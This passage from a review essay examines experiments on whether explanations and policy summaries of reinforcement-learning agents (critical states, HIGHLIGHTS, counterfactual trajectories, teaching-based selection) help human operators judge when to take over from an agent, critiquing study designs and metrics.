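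Buçinca and colleagues conclude that neither trust ratings nor prediction accuracy can be relied on to predict real performance. Their case against trust ratings is stronger, because the ratings reversed between the two experiments. Prediction accuracy was equal for the two explanations, so it did not reveal a difference that mattered when people made decisions. The team suspects that people who have to predict the AI must study its explanation, whereas people with a decision to make can skip it. In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while deciding, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had. Asking operators to think aloud may therefore change the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

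An explanation can also help people predict an AI while making them less likely to correct its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. People who saw a simple formula with two features were best at predicting the model's output. But people who saw either a simple or a complex formula were less likely to correct the model when it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people. In a later experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual apartments, so the formula had probably drawn attention away from them.

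Testing whether a person can predict the next action has a further problem when the agent acts over time. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a person can predict single actions without understanding what the agent is trying to achieve. The test also rules out any explanation that mentions the next action, even though an operator may need to know it.

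*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) still uses this method. It had 50 people work out which action a decision tree would choose in the game Ms. Pacman and then rate their trust in it. The tree was a simplified copy of the agent's policy, so people were predicting the copy's actions rather than the agent's. A copy that agrees with its agent more often can still perform worse. In a moon-landing game, a tree that matched one agent's action in 78% of states earned 45.6% of that agent's reward, while another copy that matched it in 73% earned 198.4%.

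In other tests, people answer questions about the agent as a whole. Menkes and colleagues ran a pilot in which people picked out the agent they had seen in a summary. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), Towers, Du and colleagues asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was pursuing, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. People answered correctly 53.0% of the time with videos of the agent in similar situations from its training, 34.9% with forecasts of its future rewards, 28.7% with descriptions of its next action, and 22.5% with heat maps of what had influenced that action. Although the reward forecasts came second in accuracy, people rated them lowest for ease and understanding. They said they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos (3.50 against 3.56 out of 5), but when they felt "very confident"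 about an answer based on a next-action description, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

Identifying the agent's goal is closer to what an operator needs, since an agent can move smoothly towards the wrong result. But an operator may know the goal and still not know where the agent will fail to reach it.

In experiments with other kinds of AI, explanations also raised people's confidence without much gain in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised people's confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had 28 people predict a language model's answers to follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, and their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%.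 An operator who became more confident but no more accurate would probably raise the threshold for intervening, as in the last row of the road table.

Choosing between paused clips is the substitute that comes closest to a takeover. Menkes and colleagues showed 160 people a five-episode summary of a simulated car's driving. They then showed each person pairs of paused scenes and asked which scene they would take control in. Five of the ten pairs had a right answer, because the car was about to drive badly in one scene. People shown a summary that scored higher on the researchers' criterion chose better than people shown a lower-scoring one (p = 0.02).

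Making people choose one scene from each pair has the advantage of measuring their sensitivity separately from their threshold for taking over, since a trusting person and a nervous person must both pick one. For the same reason, the test can't show whether people would take over too often or too seldom on a real drive. Pausing the scene also removed the time pressure, and nobody had to steer afterwards. The researchers had planted the fault by making the car follow a crude policy whenever it was in the leftmost lane. Because both groups saw a summary, the result shows that one summary was better than the other, but doesn't show whether either was better than none.

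### Models in place of participants

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested whether AI models could stand in for human participants by giving 14 models adapted versions of five earlier experiments on explanations. The average correlation between the models' and the original participants' rankings of the explanations was 0.65, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). The correlation was 0.67 in the experiment closest to supervision, where participants had to decide when to rely on an AI's advice.

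That second figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The experiment had only three conditions, and nine of the 14 models scored 0.5, the score for a ranking with two neighbours swapped. A random order of three items scores at least that high half the time. Kenny and colleagues also left a second version of the experiment out of their main results because the models did the task too well without advice. They recommend using models to complement user tests. None of the five experiments involved taking over from an agent.

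Other work suggests that models would be especially poor substitutes for operators. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who worked with the same agent on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and pushed back less often when something went wrong, and a study of interventions has to measure that pushback. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models could recover the direction of an effect on people but not reliably its size. Size matters for takeovers because a small gain in hits may not outweigh the extra false alarms. In the experiment on predicting a language model's answers, a model used as the judge matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. Simulated participants may help to weed out bad explanations before an experiment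 with people, but they can't yet replace one.

### What a sufficient experiment needs

An experiment can show that an explanation improves interventions only if operators can really take over from the agent and lose something, such as time or points, when they do. Without a penalty, they can take over whenever they have the slightest doubt. The agent must also do well in some situations and fail in others, because someone who always intervenes would get a perfect score on a test made up only of failures.

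Researchers should randomly assign some participants to a comparison group that supervises the same agent without an explanation. If the explanation consists of clips, another group should watch randomly chosen clips for the same length of time, because watching the agent at all may teach people something.

Experiments should use faults the agent already has rather than ones researchers plant. Planted faults provide plenty of failures and a clear right answer, but each tends to have a clear boundary, such as one lane, that makes it easy to explain and remember. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) studied natural faults in a real car, including a habit of stopping for a vehicle that was not there. They replayed events from the road to 120 people online. Those who saw the car's explanations agreed less with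 the driver's mistaken beliefs than a control group that saw generic explanations. The experiment measured beliefs, and participants never took control of the car.

Natural failures may be too rare to study in a short session. Researchers could run the agent for a long time, collect the situations where it failed, and mix them with ordinary ones. Participants would see failures more often than real operators do, and would probably intervene more readily as a result. Their sensitivity should therefore carry over to real use better than their threshold.

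*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) recommends recording the situation, the agent's actions, the timing of people's responses and what happened afterwards, even when the agent chose to stay silent. In a simulator, researchers can also determine whether each takeover was needed by copying the state at that moment, letting the agent continue, and comparing the two outcomes. To check for missed interventions, they can copy a state where nobody intervened and have a person take over. They can test an agent that edits files in the same way by running it on a copy of the project.

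## Does it help to show the situations the agent treats as critical?

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) argue in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that people should see how an agent acts in its critical states, the few situations where its choice matters most. In their example, a passenger who learns that a self-driving car has covered a million miles without an accident still doesn't know what kinds of traffic it can't handle. They hope that a short set of critical states can teach people in minutes what they would otherwise learn slowly, by watching the agent fail.

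### How to find the critical states

One definition uses the agent's action probabilities. A state is critical if their entropy, H, falls below a threshold t:

H(π(·|s)) < t

Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices, so low entropy means a strong preference. An agent that picks each of four actions a quarter of the time has an entropy of 2 bits. If it instead brakes 97% of the time and picks each of the other three actions 1% of the time, its entropy is 0.24 bits.

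The other definition uses the agent's estimated Q-values:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The left-hand side is what the agent expects to lose by picking an action at random instead of the best one.

The entropy definition works only if the agent acts randomly when the choice doesn't matter, and ordinary reinforcement learning gives it no reason to. Suppose holding speed on an empty road is worth 80 points and slowing slightly is worth 79.9. An agent that maximises reward alone will hold speed every time. Its entropy will be zero, just as it is at a red light, and every state will look critical.

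Huang and colleagues avoid this problem with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which pays the agent a bonus for randomness. At each step the agent earns

reward + α × H(π(·|s))

where α sets how much the randomness is worth. Under this rule, the best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), with Q now including future bonuses. If α is 1 and the car's only options are the two above, it will hold speed about 52% of the time and slow down 48% of the time. At a red light, where the wrong action might be worth 280 points less, it will brake practically every time. Low entropy now marks the states where acting randomly would be expensive.

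Huang and colleagues found the Q-value definition more reliable in practice, because a policy can raise its entropy without making the agent's behaviour more varied. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands, the agent can choose at random among commands above the cap that all turn the wheel equally far.

Many critical states are near-duplicates, so showing the highest-scoring ones would waste the viewer's time. For their driving experiment, Huang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the 10% of states with the highest scores. They sorted these 1,000 states into ten clusters with k-means++, a standard method for grouping similar items, and showed people the most critical state from each cluster. They measured similarity by comparing the outputs of the last hidden layer of the agent's neural network. If the network doesn't distinguish an occupied crosswalk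 from an empty one, both may end up in the same cluster, and the viewer will see only one of them.

### Three ways to score importance

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In a later experiment with Ms. Pacman, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used the gap between the best and second-best actions, because the game has redundant moves that agents ignore and that always have low Q-values.

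Two invented states show how much these scores can differ for a car with five possible actions. On an empty road beside a barrier, four actions are worth 80 points each, and steering into the barrier is worth −200. At a red light, braking is worth 80 and the other four actions are worth −200 each.

| Score | Empty road beside a barrier | Red light |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (Amir and Amir) | 280 | 280 |
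| Best minus average (Huang and colleagues) | 56 | 224 |
| Best minus second best (Septon and colleagues) | 0 | 280 |

The best-minus-worst score doesn't distinguish the two states, because one absurd option is enough to make a state look important. Amir and Amir concede that their score may not make sense when there are many possible actions, since an agent will never consider the worst of them. The gap between the best and second-best actions can make an important state look unimportant. It would be zero at a red light where gentle and firm braking work equally well. Comparing the best action with the average handles these examples best, though the result depends on how finely the designers divide up the actions.

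All three scores rely on the agent's own estimates. An agent that has never learned that red lights matter will assign similar values to braking and driving on, so the red light won't appear among its critical states. Amir and Amir warn that weak agents may fail to recognise states that people would consider important.

In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) compared scores of this kind with the reward lost through mistakes. They replaced an agent's next few actions with random ones in two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider, and measured how much reward it lost on average. Depending on the agent, the score was the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values or log probabilities. They describe the relationship between this score and the measured loss as "noisy, weak". Even a Pong agent that won almost every point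 seemed to underrate some important moments.

Grushin and colleagues also looked at the moment just before the agent died in Beamrider. The score at that moment was among the highest 5% in 47% of cases for one agent and 22% for another. Both figures are well above the 5% expected by chance, but a selection of the top 5% would still have left out most of the fatal moments.

The scores also rose late. Grushin and colleagues converted them into a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take before its expected loss is likely to pass a set limit. With the stricter of two limits, one agent's margin averaged 0.97 actions over whole games and 0.99 four steps before it died, so it gave no warning. The other agent's margin had fallen by then, from an average of 3.09 to 0.82, but four steps of an Atari game take well under a second.

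A high score means that the agent's choice matters. It doesn't predict failure, because the agent may choose very well. The viewer has to see what the agent does in a critical state to learn anything about where to intervene.

### Choosing the better Pacman player

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that Amir and Amir built on their score, produces short videos. In their experiments, it ran an agent through 50 simulated games and kept the five most important moments, replacing the least important whenever it found a more important one. Each clip showed 40 consecutive states and ended ten states after the important one, so that viewers could see what the decision led to. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, so a less important moment can stay if it differs from the rest.

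Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which gave them average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. People watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus if they picked the better player.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the agent's play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the agent trained for 400 games with the one trained for 2,000. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. Amir and Amir suspect this was because the best agent took more risks early on, which some viewers read as a sign that it would soon lose. In the second experiment, with 48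 people, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with the more varied summaries as with ordinary HIGHLIGHTS, but only when people compared the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart.

Participants in the second experiment chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that someone who watches a short summary may think it is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

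The benefit also depends on the setting. Septon and colleagues asked people to work out an agent's priorities, such as whether a car prioritised speed or staying in the right-hand lane. HIGHLIGHTS worked better than randomly sampled clips in a Ms. Pacman experiment with 159 people, but made no significant difference in a simulated highway experiment with 127 people. The researchers suspect that agents on the highway had too little room to behave differently. *I Don't Think So* (2021) also points out that if two agents act alike in the important states, their HIGHLIGHTS summaries may look alike even though one agent is much better overall.

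HIGHLIGHTS is still a common baseline. *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, compared it with a newer method that summarises policies in text. But none of these experiments had a person take control from the agent. A general impression of skill can be enough to pick the better of two agents, but an operator needs to know when a particular agent will fail.

### An argument about when to take over

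Huang and colleagues illustrate their argument about takeovers with a car that treats three situations as critical: a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and an empty crosswalk. One person sees this and refuses to ride because the car has no reason to stop at an empty crosswalk. Another accepts the car but notices that the critical situations shown don't include a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and gets ready to take over if that happens.

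Once the car is running, two questions settle what the operator should do in any state.

| Does the operator consider the state critical? | Does the agent treat it as critical? | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Leave the agent alone, because its choice hardly matters |
| Yes | Yes | Leave the agent alone, because the operator has seen and approved what it does there |
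| Yes | No | Take over immediately |

An operator who had not seen the agent's critical states couldn't tell the last two rows apart, and might brake at every red light to be safe. If the argument is right, showing operators these states should reduce both needless and missed interventions, which reassurance alone cannot do.

The argument assumes that the operator knows which states the agent treats as critical, but the operator has seen only ten of them. If none of the ten shows a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, the agent may not treat that situation as critical, or the summary may have left it out. An operator who approves of the car's behaviour at one red light also can't be sure that it will stop at the next, which may be half hidden behind a tree.

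The advice to take over immediately is also too strong. An agent that rates its options about equally may still pick a good one. If it chooses at random among five actions, three of which would be fine, it fails 40% of the time. In the invented road example, taking over was worthwhile when the chance of failure was above 50% for mild failures, or above one in fifteen (about 7%) for severe ones. A 40% chance therefore justifies a takeover only if failures are severe.

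Finally, the operator has to judge well which situations are critical. Huang and colleagues assume that the operator is an expert. They think this is reasonable for people who supervise cars or factory robots, but may not be for more complex tasks.

### The Pong experiment

Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to particular flaws in a set of critical states. They used the table-tennis game Pong, where the agent has time to correct a wrong move unless the ball is about to reach its paddle. They put together five sets by hand rather than taking critical states from a trained agent. One set was correct. Another lacked a critical state in which the paddle had to move up immediately. Two sets each included a state that wasn't critical, an error that was more obvious in one set than in the other. The last set showed the agent making a wrong move.

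The experiment had 72 participants in six groups. Five groups each saw one of the sets, and the sixth read only that the policy wins in 95% of cases. Everyone then said, for each of six paused scenes, whether they would take over. Before seeing anything about the agent, participants had agreed that only two of these scenes were critical.

Seeing the agent make a mistake had the clearest effect. People who had seen the wrong move trusted the agent less than those who had seen the correct set, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). They also took over significantly more often in one of the critical scenes and in a third scene that was only weakly critical, so one bad clip made them more cautious even where the risk was small.

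The argument in the table implies that people should take over in scenes like the one missing from the set of critical states. But people who saw the incomplete set did not trust the agent significantly less. Those who saw a set with a missing or superfluous critical state tended to take over more often in the critical scenes, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11). Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple. A missing state is also harder to notice than a superfluous one.

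People who saw the correct set tended to take over less than people who had read only the winning percentage, but almost half still chose to take over in a critical scene similar to one the agent had just handled correctly. Huang and colleagues mention no penalty for taking over, which may partly explain why so many did. With about 12 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed moderate effects.

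### The driving experiment

The main experiment used real critical states from two trained policies that steered a simulated car past slower traffic. One policy had 10,000 rounds of training and crashed once every 700 time steps on average. The other had 3,000 rounds and crashed once every 640, or about 9% more often. Some crashes were unavoidable because the agent could steer but not brake. The less trained policy also failed in a few simple situations that the other had learned to handle.

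Each of the 60 participants learned about both policies from either ten critical states per policy, a minute of continuous driving, or randomly chosen states. They then rated how likely they were to take over in a series of paused scenes, seven of which were critical. The group that saw random states controlled for the effect of simply watching the car.

Only the people who had seen critical states took over significantly more from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also tended to say they trusted the better policy more, but the differences were not significant. Their answers did differ significantly on whether they agreed with the policy about which states were critical (p = 0.01). Two of the worse policy's critical states were plainly not critical, and people may have noticed this.

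People who saw critical states were also less likely than people in the other two groups to take over from either policy. Seeing critical states therefore made people more confident in both policies, as well as better at telling them apart. The added confidence was probably an improvement with the better policy, but it may have been harmful with the worse one. Huang and colleagues report the drop in takeovers across all seven critical scenes, and the worse policy fails in at least two of them. People who saw critical states may therefore have missed more of the interventions that the worse policy needed than the other groups did, even though they were better at distinguishing the policies.

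It is also unclear whether people learned where the worse policy fails. They were consistently more inclined to take over from it, but that could reflect a lower opinion of the whole policy. To test this, the experiment would have needed to compare how inclined people were to take over in scenes where the worse policy fails and in critical scenes it can handle.

Seeing two policies probably made the task easier as well. Contrast is one of four steps in the variation theory of learning, which Robohub's *How to help humans understand robots* applies to robots. A person with only one car has nothing to contrast it with, and may not realise that its critical states are unusually simple or odd. The participants also never took control, so the experiment can't show whether their takeovers would have been in time or led to fewer crashes.

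### What people infer from a few examples

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on people to generalise correctly from the states they saw, and suggest showing extra states where people are likely to generalise wrongly. This would require knowing how people generalise, which a much larger study has examined with language models.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left the estimate unchanged, so the researchers focused on pairs likely to change it. They collected 18,972 examples.

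Vafa and colleagues then used these examples to predict which questions people would trust various models to answer. When mistakes did little harm, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes did serious harm, the trend reversed, because people became overconfident about the largest models after seeing only a little of what they could do. The researchers give the example of an imaginary model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who sees it solve multivariable problems will naturally trust it with single-variable ones.

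Driving is very different from answering exam questions, but the same inference could mislead an operator. Someone who watches a clip of a car merging smoothly into dense traffic may assume that it can manage a quiet junction, though it may have had little practice at those. Showing critical states encourages this inference because they tend to be the most demanding moments.

Dramatic events can also distract people from other information. In a pilot study by Menkes and colleagues, people who saw a collision in an agent's summary tended to link that agent with other collision scenes, regardless of its speed or lane changes. For newer agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists as an open question whether users perceive reliability accurately, and calls for studies that follow people as they gain experience.

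### When the agent leaves familiar conditions

Even an operator who generalised perfectly from critical states might learn little about how the agent behaves in unfamiliar conditions. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, object that critical states come from the agent's runs in its training environment. They imagine an agent that always starts in the top-left room of a small building and has learned a nearly fixed route to its goal. No selection of clips from those runs will show what the agent does in a room it never enters. Similarly, a self-driving car's most critical moments on its usual roads may reveal nothing about how it would handle a diversion through a building site.

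One remedy, used by Frost and colleagues, is to let the agent run, pause it at a random moment, and have a separate exploratory policy take over for a fixed number of steps to move it somewhere unusual. The agent then resumes control, and the viewer watches what it does. Frost and colleagues call these clips counterfactual trajectories because they show what the agent would do if it found itself in that place. Another option is to place the agent directly in random states, but many of these could never occur.

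If the designers don't know what conditions the agent will meet, the exploratory policy tries to cover all reachable states equally. If they do know, it can favour the likely states. Frost and colleagues also describe which changes the method should be able to handle. The car examples here are invented.

| What changes after training | Example | Should the clips help? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts somewhere it could have reached in training | In the wrong lane before a junction | Yes |
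| The agent starts somewhere it could not have reached | On a kind of road missing from the simulator | Probably not |
| The surroundings change, but the agent's internal picture of them stays much the same | A roadside fence has gone | Yes |
| Actions have different effects everywhere | Ice on every road | Probably not |
| Actions have different effects in a few places | One icy bend | Partly: they can show what the car does after a skid, but not that it will skid |

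The method therefore covers only unfamiliar states that the training environment can produce. This probably excludes many of the changes that worry drivers most, such as heavy snow.

Frost and colleagues tested only the change in the first row. Participants watched ten clips of an agent in a building with four rooms and then answered ten questions about how it would behave from a different starting point. In one task they picked the agent's real behaviour from three videos, and in the other they predicted whether it would reach its goal.

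| Clips shown | Picked the real behaviour | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36% | 69% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

On the first task, with only ten people in each group, counterfactual trajectories were significantly better than both alternatives but hardly better than guessing. On the second task, with 17 to 21 people in each group, the differences were not significant.

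The 4% and the 15% are the most revealing figures, because guessing would get about a third of the answers right. The random and critical clips showed a room where the agent usually succeeded, but the questions used a room where it usually failed. One of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeded in that second room. People probably chose it because they had only seen the agent do well. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. An operator must not make this generalisation, and showing critical states did little to prevent it.

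Results on the second task were also less impressive than they look. Participants judged two agents, each of which could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always predicted failure would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups. Simply telling people that each agent usually fails outside its one room might have taught them more than the clips did.

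Counterfactual trajectories might still work better with more practice or with viewers who know the system. Frost and colleagues recruited online workers who probably had little experience of such agents, and they suggest trying the method with developers. According to Robohub, researchers often show people many examples of a robot doing the same task, whereas variation theory holds that well-chosen differences reveal what repetition can't. Saulières describes a 2024 method that seeks such variety by altering the agent's starting state with an evolutionary algorithm. Frost and colleagues could program their exploratory policy by hand because their building was simple enough. For a car in traffic, designers would have to train one, and the operator wouldn't see the situations it missed.

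## How can a summary be chosen for someone who may have to take over?

Researchers who look for critical states score each state by how much the agent's choice matters there, and leave viewers to generalise from the result. Another approach is to predict what viewers will conclude from a set of clips, and to choose the set that leads them to the right conclusions. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, treated this as a teaching problem. If T is a summary containing k states and the agent's action in each, the best summary is the one with the highest value of

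ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

Here M is a model of how the viewer generalises, π̂(T, M) is the policy such a viewer would infer from the summary, π* is the agent's real policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

### Two models of the viewer

Lage and colleagues compared two versions of M. An imitating viewer expects the agent to do whatever it did in the most similar state in the summary. A goal-inferring viewer infers the agent's goal from its actions, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, and then predicts the actions that would achieve that goal. After watching a delivery robot go round a puddle, the imitating viewer expects it to go round similarly shaped puddles. The goal-inferring viewer may conclude that the robot avoids water, and expect it to stay out of the rain as well.

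These viewers need different clips. For the imitating viewer, the algorithm adds one state at a time, choosing the one that most reduces wrong predictions about the remaining states. For the goal-inferring viewer, it looks for clips that rule out wrong goals. For example, a clip of a robot taking four extra steps to avoid a puddle rules out any goal that penalises entering the puddle less than taking four extra steps.

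A summary made for a viewer who infers the agent's goals can be nearly useless to one who imitates its actions. On a grid of coloured tiles with different rewards, a simulated goal-inferring viewer predicted 91% of the agent's other actions from such a summary, while a simulated imitating viewer predicted 24%.

Lage and colleagues tested which model fits people by giving 147 participants one of the summaries and asking them to predict nine actions. Some saw the grid, and others saw an agent prescribing drugs to simulated HIV patients, with the names of the disease and drugs disguised. Afterwards, the participants described how they had made their predictions.

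| | HIV treatment | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Described imitation | 78% | 15% |
| Described inferring goals | One person | 27% |
| Correct predictions, summary made for imitation | 45% | 38% |
| Correct predictions, summary made for inferring goals | 33% | 37% |
| Guessing | 25% | 20% |

Neither model, imitation or goal inference, fits people in general. Matching the summary to the viewer helped in the HIV treatment task, where nearly everyone who described a method was imitating, but made no difference in the grid task. Lage and colleagues suspect that people imitate when a task is unfamiliar. In the grid task, people who described inferring a goal predicted 66% of actions correctly, and those who described imitating predicted 27%. This doesn't prove inferring goals is the better method, because anyone who happened to spot the goal would both describe it and predict well. Some participants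 also relied on things neither model included, such as the agent's position on the screen.

Goal inference was more common in Narayan (2025), *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, where people had to explain their predictions about two simulated robots. Of 25 people, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, and only two mostly referred to examples they had seen. But they had learned from clips chosen to suit goal inference, which may have encouraged it.

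Designers can also find out what each person believes about the agent. *PPS* (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, 2024) describes a program that starts with a list of policies the user might think a robot follows. The program asks the user what the robot will do in the states where the answers best distinguish these beliefs, then picks examples that should move the user towards the real policy, and repeats the process. *PPS* reports that this helped in simulations and in an experiment with 30 people. For a self-driving car, the list might include "drives equally well in every lane", and the questions would reveal which operators believed it. The program can't recognise a mistaken belief that isn't on the list.

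### Three ways to score a summary

Menkes and colleagues wanted summaries for an operator who can take over for h steps at a cost of c. They record many episodes of the agent's driving, search for the small subset with the best score, and show it to the operator before the drive. They propose three scores and calculate each on recorded episodes kept out of the summary.

The first two scores use ensembles, which are groups of neural networks that learn the same thing separately. One ensemble estimates Q-values from all the recorded episodes. Another estimates them from the candidate summary alone, and stands in for the viewer. The first score is

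average of Var(Q_summary(s, a)) / Var(Q_all(s, a))

where s and a are the first state and action of each held-out episode, and Var is the variance among an ensemble's estimates. Lower is better. The score rewards summaries that leave the stand-in viewer certain about what will follow.

Menkes and colleagues hope this will favour clips of complex situations, where even networks trained on every episode give different values. Dividing by Var(Q_all) seems to work against that aim. Suppose adding a clip would lower the viewer's variance by 1 in either of two states. The ratio would fall by 0.25 in a complex state where Var(Q_all) is 4, but by 10 in a simple state where Var(Q_all) is 0.1. The score also can't detect when the networks agree on a wrong value.

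The second score measures whether the values are right:

average of (mean Q_all(s, a) − mean Q_summary(s, a))²

Again, lower is better. Because the errors are squared, misjudging a situation by 20 points counts four times as much as misjudging it by 10, so the score favours summaries that prevent large misjudgements. Of the three scores, this one is closest to what the takeover rule requires, which is an estimate of what will happen if the agent carries on. But the networks are trained by deep Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step. Networks trained on a faulty car's drives may therefore estimate how well a car could do by avoiding the fault from then on, which would make leaving the car alone look better than it is.

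For the third score, a classifier learns to imitate the agent from the clips in the summary, and the score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the agent's real actions:

average of log P(a | s)

Higher scores are better. A classifier that gives the real action a probability of 90% scores −0.1, and one that gives it 1% scores −4.6, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. Menkes and colleagues chose this method because they thought people would interpret a summary in a similar way. But the best evidence for imitation in Lage and colleagues' experiment came from an unfamiliar medical task. Most people know a good deal about traffic, so they may interpret a summary of it differently.

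A more serious problem with the third score is that it counts every recorded moment equally, so common situations dominate it. Menkes and colleagues object to Lage and colleagues' criterion for this reason, using the example of a car that changes lanes pointlessly on an empty road. Suppose a car has a fault that appears in 5% of the recorded moments, and designers must choose between two summaries.

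| | Probability given to the real action on ordinary road | Probability given to it where the fault appears | Score if the fault fills 5% of moments | Score if it fills 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 90% | 20% | −0.18 | −0.48 |
| Summary B | 80% | 90% | −0.22 | −0.19 |

A reader can learn about the fault from summary B, but A gets the better third score unless the fault is common.

### The search for the best subset

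There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five from 1,000 recorded episodes, and calculating any of the scores for one candidate requires training a new model. Menkes and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm. It starts with random subsets, and in each generation it keeps some of the best, combines episodes from two good subsets to make new ones, and adds some entirely new subsets. All three scores improved over the generations, but this kind of search isn't guaranteed to find the best summary.

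A good score did not ensure that viewers would draw the right lesson, because collisions dominated their judgement in the pilot, whereas a classifier treats a collision like any other set of states and actions. Menkes and colleagues conclude that the scores may need additional rules of thumb. For example, a summary could show a crash beside a similar scene that the agent handled well, so that viewers look for what made the difference.

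### What the takeover experiment tested

The main study, in which 160 people chose between paused scenes, tested only the third score. The summaries had five episodes because pilot participants found seven too many. The planted fault in the leftmost lane was a policy built around a single action, either speeding up or slowing down. People who had seen a high-scoring summary were more likely than those who had seen a low-scoring one to recognise that this lane needed intervention, and they made better choices.

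This is encouraging evidence that the choice of clips affects what people learn about a fault, but weaker evidence for the score. The faulty lane was one of four, so the fault may have appeared in much of the recorded driving, and the table above shows that the third score does well with common faults. The low-scoring summary may also have contained little driving in the leftmost lane. If so, the result mainly shows that people need to see a fault to learn it. A comparison with random clips or with HIGHLIGHTS would have been a harder test.

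Participants faced no penalty for taking over, and the scores do not reflect when a takeover is worthwhile. Menkes and colleagues include the cost c, the duration h and the human's policy in their definition of the problem, but none of the three formulas uses any of them. If c were so high that no takeover was worthwhile, the search would still select the same five episodes. It would also select the same episodes for a racing driver as for a learner.

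Menkes and colleagues first presented this work at two workshops in 2024 as *Trust me on this*. They planned more realistic experiments on how well people work with the agent, but do not appear to have published any by December 2026. Hallak and Amir have since worked with others on written summaries.

### A score built from the takeover rule

A summary should help operators make better takeovers, even if they still can't predict much of what the agent does. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) addresses a simpler version of this problem, in which a person decides whether to answer a question or let an AI answer it. Its method chooses examples to show the person so that the person and the AI make as few errors as possible together.

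One method assumes that the person starts with a habit, such as relying on the AI for every hard question, and that each example they see replaces this habit with a lesson for all questions that are similar enough. The algorithm adds examples one at a time. At each step, it chooses the example and the range of questions its lesson should cover to remove the most errors. This requires knowing how often the person would be wrong without the AI.

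In simulations with 30 examples, Mozannar and colleagues measured how far the team fell short of always using whichever party was more likely to be right.

| What the algorithm knew about the simulated person | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Habits and skill | 6.4 |
| Skill but not habits | 6.9 |
| Habits but not skill | 13.5 |
| (No teaching) | 16.7 |

Teaching lost most of its benefit when the algorithm did not know the person's skill, but a rough estimate was enough. The algorithm could misjudge the person's error rate on each topic by up to 25 percentage points with no noticeable loss.

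An experiment with real people gave less clear results. Fifty participants worked through nine examples and wrote down a lesson from each. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, yet only 25 of the 50 described its strengths and weaknesses correctly. Those 25 scored 62.8 out of 100 on later questions, compared with 53.5 for the others, though they may just have been more careful. The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, hardly more than the 57.6 of an untaught group, which had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers before deciding. The algorithm had no information about these participants' skill, and that information had mattered most in the simulations.

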